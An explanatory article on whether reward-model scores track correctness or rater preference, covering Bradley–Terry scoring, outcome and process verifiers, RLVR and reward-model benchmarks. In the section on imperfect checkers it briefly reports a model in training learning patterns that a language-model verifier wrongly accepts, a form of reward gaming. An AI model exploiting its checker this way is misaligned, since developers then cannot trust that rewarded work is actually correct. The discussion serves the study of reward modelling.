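# Do checkable mathematics and code show that reward scores measure quality?

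## Reward scores, automatic checkers and the argument from checkable tasks

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward score. Developers of large language models use these scores to pick the best of several responses and to train the language models. In training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human judgments, this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

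Some people think a reward score estimates which responses raters would choose. Others think it estimates how good a response is, which raters can misjudge. Mathematics and programming seem like the place to settle this disagreement, because a computer can check whether an answer is right without relying on anyone's taste.

### Learning from pairs

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. To train its InstructGPT language models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six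 comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ replaces the strength with a score $r_i$ that can take any value, positive or negative. The formula becomes

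$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%.

The reward model itself usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers attach a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. For a prompt $x$ they run both the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ through it and compute the loss

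$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one point below. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to making the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model.

Now add the same constant $c$ to every score:

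$$\sigma\big((r_i + c) - (r_j + c)\big) = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability or loss, because the constant cancels. Scores of 2 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of 102 and 101. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a slightly stronger version, in which the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and a high score does not show that a response is good in absolute terms. OpenAI set the zero point for InstructGPT by shifting the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero. The score is also not the probability that a response is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it a "learned preference signal" that needs a separate calibration step before anyone uses it as a measure of confidence.

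Reward scores could measure quality even though their zero point is a convention, just as thermometers measure temperature even though the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention.

### Two readings of the score

On the preference reading, a reward score estimates which responses raters would choose. The best reason for this reading is that the data contain only choices. A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices and tested on how well it predicts others, and nothing in the loss refers to how good a response is. Christiano and colleagues treat the learned reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", meaning a factor that nobody observes directly. They compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. In the InstructGPT work, the difference between two rewards likewise represents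 the log odds that a human labeler prefers one response to the other.

The preference reading also explains why scores depend on who rates the responses and what instructions they are given. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. When the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted those four groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time. This small drop is consistent with either reading. The instructions matter more. OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the ranking of the same two responses to a harmful request could reverse. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that preferences in general cover more than output quality, for instance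 whether a model refuses requests that its developer does not want it to fulfil.

On the quality reading, a reward score estimates how good a response is, and raters' choices are evidence of that, though sometimes poor evidence. The best reason to accept this reading is that raters make mistakes and researchers build those mistakes into their models. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because raters "have a constant probability of making an error". *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a reliability between 0 and 1, the probability that the rater makes an informed judgment. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) measures annotation quality by how consistently the annotators' ranking of responses matches their ranking by utility. Raters can make errors only if there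 is something to get wrong, and the last two methods both assume a fact about the responses that a given rater can miss.

A defender of the preference reading can reply that the rater may have clicked the wrong button, made some other slip, or chosen differently than they would have with more time. On this account, the rater gets their own preference wrong, and explaining the error requires no further fact about quality.

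Agreement among raters suggests that they are judging quality, but doesn't prove it. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025), raters compared computer-made 3D models of structures. The researchers ranked the methods once with Bradley–Terry scores and once by looking for a single dimension behind all the raters' choices. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.93, which the researchers took as support for a "true 'quality' factor" behind the raters' views. However, a taste that all the raters shared would also show up as a single factor.

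The field's terms don't settle whether reward scores measure quality, either. Lambert writes of a "latent strength" that preferences reflect with noise, which suggests quality. Zhao uses "latent reward or utility", and utility can mean either a summary of someone's choices or the good that the choices aim at. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry scores in its introduction for reflecting "only relative preferences, not intrinsic quality", but refers to "underlying quality scores" in an appendix. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), human judgments go into the reward model, and the resulting score "represents response quality through a learned utility".

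The two readings predict different scores only when most raters choose the worse response, and for many tasks it is hard to say what that would mean. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. If nine in ten readers preferred the first, few people would feel confident calling those nine mistaken. Lambert contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which nine in ten people could get wrong.

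### Outcome verifiers, process reward models and RLVR

An outcome verifier checks only the end result. The simplest kind is a short program. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the boxed number at the end of the response, compares it with the correct answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the submitted program on inputs with known outputs. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers, for example, must return 55 for the tenth. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. An outcome verifier can also be a trained model, called an outcome reward model. It is trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect and predicts the probability that a new solution ends in the right answer. Because the labels depend only on the final answer,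 a solution that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out is labeled correct.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. It is trained on solutions whose steps are labelled, commonly as correct, neutral or incorrect, and learns to predict each step's label from the problem and the steps before it. Lambert points out that the label concerns the step itself, so a step can be correct without bringing the solution closer to the answer. The labels can come from people or from an outcome verifier, which checks whether a language model reaches the right answer when it finishes the solution from that step. To score a whole solution, developers combine the step scores, for example by taking their average or the lowest one.

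Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on the results of an automatic check, so it needs no reward model. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, the verifier marks them, and the training algorithm makes the answers with a reward of 1 more likely. This cycle often repeats hundreds of times over the same problems. Lambert, a member of the group that coined the term, recalls that they first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because unit tests can verify many different correct programs without comparing them to a single true answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

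### The argument from checkable tasks

With these tools in hand, a defender of the quality reading can argue as follows.

1. Whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, or a program does what it has to do, does not depend on what raters think.
2. Developers can train reward scores on that fact and test them against it.
3. In mathematics and code, the quality of a response is its correctness.
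4. So a score that does well on such tests measures quality in mathematics and code.
5. Scores for other tasks come from the same kinds of model, often with the same formula, so they probably measure quality too.

Three separate claims carry the weight, and it is possible to accept one and reject the next.

Step 1 supports the existence claim, that some comparisons between responses have a right answer that does not depend on raters. This is the most modest of the three claims, and it is hard to deny for a question like the sum of the primes below 20. It rules out the extreme position that raters can never be wrong, but not the preference reading, which concerns what the score estimates. A score can track raters' choices faithfully even where some of those choices are mistakes. For programs, the claim needs a qualification, because a program is right or wrong relative to a specification,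 a statement of what it has to do, and somebody has to write that. The audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses unit tests to judge repairs to real software, challenge step 1 on this point.

Step 2 needs its own evidence, because the existence of a fact that scores could track doesn't show that they track it. To train a reward model on correctness, the developer makes a small change to the training data, labelling a correct answer to each problem "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected". Lambert notes that the result is technically still a Bradley–Terry model, with the same loss as before. Research on answer checkers would have to establish what such a score estimates. Reward-model benchmarks instead test whether models trained on raters' preferences score correct answers above incorrect ones. PRMBench, a benchmark for process reward models, tests step 2 on individual lines of reasoning.

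Step 3 is the completeness claim that, in mathematics and code, checking correctness yields the whole quality ranking. The argument depends much more on this claim than on step 1, and four of the cases bear on it. ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions in which people have marked the earliest error, includes right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. Proof grading raises the question of how to rank proofs that all fail, some of them narrowly, and experiments on the legibility of correct solutions raise the same question about solutions that succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the maintainers of software projects review AI-written code that had already passed its tests.

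Step 5 is the extension claim, that what holds for scores in mathematics and code also holds for scores on other tasks. The closest thing to a unit test for an essay or a piece of medical advice is a rubric, a list of criteria that an evaluator, often another language model, applies one at a time. In the simplest version that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes, the reward is a weighted sum of the marks for each criterion. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, rubric scoring was used in the later training stages of models like Google's Gemini 2.5. But someone has to choose the criteria and the weights, and there is no answer key to show whether accuracy should count for twice as much as relevance. The reward-model benchmarks provide only indirect evidence about this step, because they test whether scores from raters carry over to correctness, whereas the extension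 claim goes from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

### Three solutions to one problem

A language model might write three solutions to the earlier problem of adding the primes below 20. The first is clear. It lists the eight primes, adds them in order and boxes 77. The second is muddled. It leaves out 2 and gets 75, then recounts twice before finding the missing prime and boxing 77. The third is as tidy as the first, but it wrongly counts 1 as a prime and boxes 78.

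The verifier gives both correct solutions a 1 and the wrong one a 0, whatever a hurried rater might have thought of the wrong one's neat layout. That ranking illustrates the existence claim. The verifier doesn't rank the clear solution above the muddled one, since both are correct and get the same score.

The same gap appears if a developer trains a Bradley–Terry model on the verifier's marks. They supply two pairs, clear over wrong and muddled over wrong, so the loss is

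$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{clear}} - r_{\text{wrong}}) - \log \sigma(r_{\text{muddled}} - r_{\text{wrong}}).$$

If the model scores the clear solution 3, the muddled one 1 and the wrong one 0, the loss is about 0.36. Swapping the scores of the clear and muddled solutions leaves the loss unchanged. If the trained model scores the clear solution higher, that preference did not come from these labels.

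How to interpret the missing pair depends on the completeness claim, that correctness is the whole of quality. If the claim is true, the clear and the muddled solution are equally good, and the verifier's tie reflects that. Otherwise, the tie only means that nobody has compared them. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They kept the pairs marked equal, which pulled the clips' scores together, and left out those marked impossible to compare. Chosen-and-rejected data cannot record ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of Bradley–Terry, though the fault lies more with the labels than with the formula, which gives each of two answers with equal scores a one-half probability of being preferred.

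Plain RLVR treats the two solutions as equally good, since both earn the same reward. Lambert points out that the training algorithm can't learn from a problem the model solves every time, because all the answers score the same. A model that always reaches 77 will therefore learn nothing more from this problem, even if its solutions are badly written.

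## What a score learned from right and wrong answers estimates

A program that checks solutions against the known answer gives the clear and the muddled solution of the primes problem the same reward. At test time there is often no answer key, so developers rely on an outcome reward model instead. It might give one solution 0.9 and another 0.6, and these scores look more like measurements of quality than 1 and 0 do.

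### The grade-school verifier of 2021

OpenAI built an early and influential model of this kind. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil could solve all of them, but the language models of the time often failed.

The researchers trained one language model, the generator, on 7,500 of the problems. They had it write 100 solutions to each and labelled every solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions, the verifier scored them, and the researchers took the highest-scoring one as the answer.

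With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model answering directly, a gain about equal to making the model 30 times larger. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that direct training would need a model of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test problems. But two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a verifier. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported 96.7% without any verifier, by taking the most common of eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model.

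In the 2021 experiments, a small verifier could usefully rank the solutions of a much larger generator, which led the researchers to suspect that it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more candidates, up to about 400, and then fell. With enough candidates, the verifier mistakenly gives some wrong solution the highest score.

### Why the score is a probability

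Suppose the verifier cannot tell the solutions in some group apart, and a share $p$ of them are correct. It has to give them all the same score $q$. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the average loss over the group is

$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The derivative is

$$L'(q) = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero exactly when $q = p$. If nine in ten of these solutions are correct, the best score for each is 0.9. Cobbe and colleagues actually used squared error by default. Its average, $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, is also lowest at $q = p$, which fits their finding that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

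An answer that scores 0.9 is estimated to be more likely correct than one that scores 0.6. The higher score doesn't mean the answer is better, just as a 90% chance of rain doesn't mean heavier rain than a 60% chance.

A score between 0 and 1 reflects the verifier's uncertainty about whether a solution is right. Each of the ten solutions in the group is either right or wrong, and a verifier that learned to tell them apart would give nine of them a 1 and the other a 0. As verifiers improve, the scores in the middle disappear. That would be odd for a measure of quality, because a more discerning judge of essays should find more gradations between the best and the worst.

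A trained verifier might well score the clear solution to the primes problem 0.95 and the muddled one 0.7, because solutions with a lot of recounting often reach a wrong answer. Once someone sees that both solutions give 77, that reason for scoring them differently no longer applies.

The score also depends on the solutions used to train the verifier. If most of them were wrong, the verifier gives low scores at the start of a solution. Cobbe and colleagues saw the score of one correct solution start low and rise as the solution went on, and thought the large share of incorrect training solutions was the likely cause.

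In another of their examples, a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the verifier gives it a low score. That score is a mistake according to the labels, but the researchers write that the verifier "correctly assigned a low score". They were judging the solution by its reasoning, which isn't part of the labels. The verifier most likely gave the low score because reasoning of that sort usually leads to a wrong answer.

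### The same labels in a Bradley–Terry model

Lambert sums up an ordinary reward model with the question "How good is this whole answer?" and an outcome reward model with "Does this answer end up correct?" The mathematics shows that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions estimates correctness, although it looks like an ordinary reward model.

Let $d$ be the gap between the score of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. If the correct answer wins every comparison, the loss is

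$$-\log \sigma(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d}).$$

The loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out the same problem for any response that always wins in the data. In practice developers stop early, most commonly after one pass through the data, so the size of the gap depends on the length of the training and the settings, and doesn't show how much better the correct answer is.

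The gap becomes finite if some of the labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model noisy data by giving each pair a fixed chance of having its winner and loser swapped. If a share $e$ of the pairs is swapped, the average loss is

$$L(d) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(d) - e\log\sigma(-d).$$

It is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 1-e$, which gives

$$d = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

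The gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is 4.6 when 1% of the labels are flipped and 2.2 when 10% are. Reducing label errors from 10% to 1% therefore more than doubles the gap, even though the answers are the same.

When label errors are spread evenly at rate $e$, any two correct answers must get the same score, because each scores $\log((1-e)/e)$ above the same wrong answer. The clear and the muddled solution therefore tie, whereas with perfect labels the loss did not determine their order.

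Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a more general result. Suppose that for each problem $x$ the developer draws the chosen answer from one pool and the rejected answer from another, independently of each other. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the data exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

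where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of drawing answer $y$ from the chosen and the rejected pool. If the pools hold the answers labelled right and wrong, Bayes' rule turns this into

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{P(\text{right} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x,y)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the problem. Apart from that constant, the score is the log odds of the probability that an outcome verifier estimates. A verifier score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.4, and the gap between them is 1.8. Comparing the answers in pairs has extracted nothing more about their quality. It has put the same estimate on another scale.

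The gap also depends on where the errors enter. If the checker mislabels a share $e$ of single answers before the developer pairs them, a correct answer has log odds of $\log((1-e)/e)$ and a wrong answer has the negative of that. The gap is then twice as large as before, at 9.2 for a 1% error rate and 4.4 for 10%.

The checker's errors may also be unevenly spread. If it wrongly rejects 1% of clear solutions and 10% of muddled ones, perhaps because it has trouble finding the final answer in a messy text, the clear solutions score 4.6 and the muddled ones 2.2. This gap comes from the checker's trouble with the text, even though a good judge would rank the solutions the same way. A clear solution that spells out its answer in words could easily score below a muddled one that puts its answer in a box. As Zhao remarks, the source of the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn,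 including ones nobody meant to teach.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Real checkers make such errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that expects 1/3 and marks 12/36 wrong. *TinyV* finds that, in a large mathematics dataset built for RLVR, the checker failed to recognise a correct answer in over 38% of the model-written responses. A language model is a more flexible checker than a set of rules, and *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that language-model checkers are much more accurate on a fixed set of answers. They did worse once training began, because the model being trained found patterns that the checker wrongly accepted.

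How much this harms training is in dispute. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse RLVR with a checker that errs at random. They define $J$ as the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, their equation for training is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

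where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so $J$ alone decides the direction. A checker that accepts 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.55, and the model still heads towards always being right, only more slowly. Training goes backwards only if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$, as predicted.

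*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* presents evidence against the prediction that noise only slows training. In its experiments, two smaller models trained on GSM8K with deliberately corrupted rewards stayed less accurate than those trained on clean rewards, even when they could try many more answers per problem. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* disputes the assumption that errors are random, since real checkers tend to make the same mistake every time. In its arithmetic experiments, consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. The larger risk is that the checker keeps rewarding a bad habit and the model learns it.

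Rad and colleagues predict that, even with a perfect checker, the correct solution that was most common at the start of training eventually replaces the other correct ones. If a language model begins by writing a muddled solution slightly more often than a clear one, it should end up writing only the muddled one, even though both earn the same reward. This prediction comes from a simplified model of training, but it gives some reason to doubt that RLVR is neutral about whatever the checker ignores.

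### Scoring a step by where it leads

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier outputs a score after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score estimates the chance that a solution with this beginning will end in the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same idea in *Math-Shepherd* to label steps for a process reward model without paying people to read them. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, they have a language model, the completer, write eight continuations from the step, then check the final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained on hard labels, mainly for convenience.

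A continuation can repair a bad step or ruin a good one. Suppose a solution to the earlier problem about primes below 20 begins, "The primes are 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19." This is wrong because 2 is missing. If the completer corrects the mistake in six of eight continuations, the step's soft label is 6/8, even though the step is wrong.

Another solution begins, "The numbers from 1 to 19 add up to 190, so subtract 1 and all the composite numbers." This step is sound, because the composites add up to 112 and 190 − 1 − 112 = 77. But the completer has to find ten composites and add them without a mistake. If it succeeds only once in eight tries, the sound step gets 1/8, far below the wrong one.

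Hard labels can still be wrong for either step. Both steps get a 1 here, so the wrong step is labeled good. And if the completer's true chance of finishing correctly from the sound step is one in eight, all eight continuations will fail about 34% of the time, since $(7/8)^8 \approx 0.34$, and the sound step will get a 0.

Wang and colleagues checked their labels by hand on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy dropped with more continuations, apparently because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the step has a 19% chance of being labeled good with four continuations and a 34% chance with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. But the labels also got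 better with a larger completer, and clearly worse with one that had not trained on the problems, even though a step's correctness does not depend on which model continues it.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had tried continuation labels and been disappointed with the results. They argue that such labels suit a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a process reward model should evaluate the current step. To test this, they trained process reward models on 860,000 solutions with continuation labels, on the same solutions labelled by a language model, and on 264,000 solutions labelled by people.

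On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the model trained on human labels did best and the one trained on continuation labels did worst, despite its larger dataset. When solutions were fully correct, the model trained on continuation labels rightly found no error in 91% of those to grade-school problems but only 41% of those to olympiad problems, compared with 87% for the model trained on human labels. One would expect this drop if sound steps in hard problems got low labels because the completer couldn't finish the solution.

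The order was reversed for choosing the best of eight complete solutions by final answer, where continuation labels got 65.9% correct and human labels 64.9%. The difference is small but makes sense, because continuation labels estimate the chance of ending up right, which is what matters for picking a right answer. Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked better with human labels, as one would expect if each score is a separate verdict on its step. With continuation labels it was better to use only the last score, which fits reading the scores as a running forecast.

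The Qwen researchers got better results by keeping only the solutions where the continuations and the language-model judge agreed on the location of the error. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Checking final answers was therefore not enough to establish whether a step was correct, and the researchers also needed a language model to read the step itself.

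### A probability about a fact

A defender of the quality reading can accept all of this and reply that a probability of being correct is still a probability about a fact. The primes below 20 add up to 77 whatever anybody's taste. The research on noise also depends on there being a fact, since a label can only be flipped if there is a correct label. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards are flipped and adjusts the training to compensate, and Chowdhury and colleagues do much the same for pairs. When a human rater errs, a defender of the preference reading can say that the rater got their own preference wrong. That explanation doesn't work for the program that rejects 12/36, because the fraction equals 1/3 regardless of what anybody prefers.

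This reply is right about final answers. It would be a stretch to say that a verifier trained on a sound answer key predicts what raters like.

 The reply does not get from correctness to quality, though. If a correct solution is worth $v_1$, a wrong one $v_0$, and the verifier's score is $p$, the expected value of a solution is

$$p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_0.$$

Ranking solutions by $p$ also ranks them by expected value if all correct solutions are worth the same and all wrong ones are worth the same lesser amount. That assumption is the completeness claim. Suppose instead that a clear correct solution is worth 10, a muddled correct one 6, and a wrong one nothing. A clear solution with a score of 0.8 then has an expected value of 8, and a muddled one with a score of 0.9 has an expected value of 5.4, but the verifier would pick the muddled one. The values 10 and 6 couldn't be learned from its training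 labels, so somebody would have to choose them.

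## Preference-trained reward models tested on right and wrong answers

Outcome verifiers learn from answers labeled right or wrong, but most general-purpose reward models learn from the preferences of people or of a language model used in their place. If such a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones, the preferences must carry some information about correctness, and the model must have learned it. Since 2024, researchers have built several benchmarks that test whether reward models do this.

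### RewardBench and its easy pairs

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as correct if the better one scores higher. Accuracy is the share of correct items, so guessing gives 50%.

Each of the 447 mathematics pairs compares a reference solution written by a person with a language model's wrong solution from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions marked step by step. Each of the 984 code pairs compares a correct program with a buggy one, and together they cover 164 problems in six programming languages. The builders wrote that, given a verified better answer, a good reward model "will choose the correct one 100% of the time". A model that copies its raters' mistakes would score lower.

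The highest-scoring open model in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, got 97.3% on mathematics and code together, 96.9% on ordinary chat, 92.2% on safety and 76.8% on trick questions. It got 74.3% on older test sets of raters' choices, so although it was trained on preferences, it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than at predicting preferences.

That result is less impressive than it sounds because raters disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can predict them. The mathematics pairs were also easier than intended. A person wrote one solution and a machine wrote the other, so a reward model could choose correctly by telling human from machine writing. By March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) described RewardBench scores as close to saturation.

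### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers so that reward models could not use authorship as a clue to which was correct. They sampled several answers to each problem, checked the mathematics against the known result and the code with unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. They dropped problems for which GPT-4o's answers were all correct or all incorrect, which left 529 problems in mathematics and 228 in code.

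The errors can be small. One task asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, with an incorrect explanation that it rounds halves this way. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 when the task requires 3.

GPT-4o's original answers, both correct and incorrect, were long and used Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting from each answer to make a long plain version, then summarise that version to make a short one. In mathematics, the correct answers average 319 tokens in the short style, 500 in the long plain style and 720 in the Markdown style. The incorrect answers average 321, 504 and 720, so length alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

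Three correct and three incorrect versions make nine comparisons per problem, which fall into three groups:

- Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A score that depended only on content would be equally accurate in all three groups. The results for two of the models, in percent, were:

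| Reward model | Task | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 28.4 | 65.9 | 87.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 33.9 | 80.0 | 94.7 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | Mathematics | 67.4 | 68.2 | 64.9 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | Chat | 23.7 | 73.4 | 92.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average accuracy of the models in the paper, at 70.1%. It averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. In the hard group for code, where the wrong answer looked better, it picked the right answer only 30.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

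A rough calculation shows how much style matters here. Suppose the gap between two scores is the sum of a bonus for being correct and a bonus for the more elaborate style, and treat the Skywork model's accuracies in mathematics as Bradley–Terry probabilities. The log odds are then

$$\log\frac{0.659}{0.341} \approx 0.66, \qquad \log\frac{0.876}{0.124} \approx 1.95, \qquad \log\frac{0.284}{0.716} \approx -0.93.$$

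Correctness alone adds 0.66. Style adds 1.3 when it favours the correct answer and subtracts 1.6 when it favours the wrong one, so its effect is about twice as large as that of correctness.

Style does not always affect accuracy, though. In mathematics, the internlm model was about equally accurate in all three groups, but its accuracy fell to 23.7% in the hard group for chat.

Liu and colleagues also looked at Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which outputs separate scores for correctness and verbosity. The correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only for safety. In mathematics and code, the scores of correct and incorrect answers largely overlapped.

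Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models are "more akin to style preference models". This could happen in two ways. Raters may have preferred elaborate answers even when they were wrong, in which case the score predicts preferences well but the preferences are a poor guide to correctness. Or raters may have mostly chosen correct answers, which happened to be more elaborate, and the model learned to reward elaborateness instead of correctness. In that case the score is a poor measure of preferences too. We can't determine which happened from RM-Bench, because its builders didn't ask raters which answer in each pair they would choose.

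### RewardBench 2 and the scores of 2026

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one good response against three bad ones. The model has to give the good one the highest score, so guessing gets 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six sections. One section, with 183 prompts, covers mathematics, and none covers code.

For mathematics, eight language models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the reference. A small language model then judged which responses matched this reference. Neither step is reliable, since models can share a mistake and answers can differ in units or rounding, so the researchers checked every item by hand.

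Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the paper, 84.1%. It scored 77.6% on mathematics, 66.3% on following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", 84.6% on factual accuracy, 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on Focus, a section of general questions where the bad responses drift off topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, did better on mathematics (89.8%) and worse on Focus (80.5%).

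*RM-OPD* (October 2026) still tests its models on all three benchmarks. Scores have risen a good deal. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 95.3% on RewardBench, 91.1% on RewardBench 2 and 93.8% on RM-Bench for Gemini 3 Flash, and 95.5%, 92.1% and 91.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It compared responses in pairs, so its RewardBench 2 scores are higher than they would be with four responses. An older Skywork model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored 72.4% on RM-Bench in the same experiments.

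If Gemini 3 Flash made all its RM-Bench errors in the hard group, its accuracy there would still be about 81%. The sensitivity to style seen in 2024 was therefore a weakness of particular models. But a general language model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem before it judges the responses, so its success is weak evidence of how much a reward model can learn about correctness from preferences.

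### Does accuracy in mathematics carry over?

One way to test the extension claim is to see whether reward models that are good at mathematics are also good elsewhere.

Among the 21 leading models listed by Malik and colleagues, accuracy in mathematics has a correlation of about 0.74 with accuracy on precise instructions. But a program checks whether those instructions were followed, so both tasks are checkable. The correlation between mathematics and Focus, which is closer to ordinary chat, is about −0.5. It is close to zero without two Gemini models that are strong in mathematics and weak on Focus. The list includes only models with high average scores, and selecting models this way tends to hide positive correlations, so the Focus result is not strong evidence against the extension claim.

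Malik and colleagues also report a much more favourable result. Across 17 reward models, accuracy at spotting correct answers had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy at predicting human votes. However, three of the models scored very badly on nearly everything because the researchers deliberately trained them on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores drops to about 0.65.

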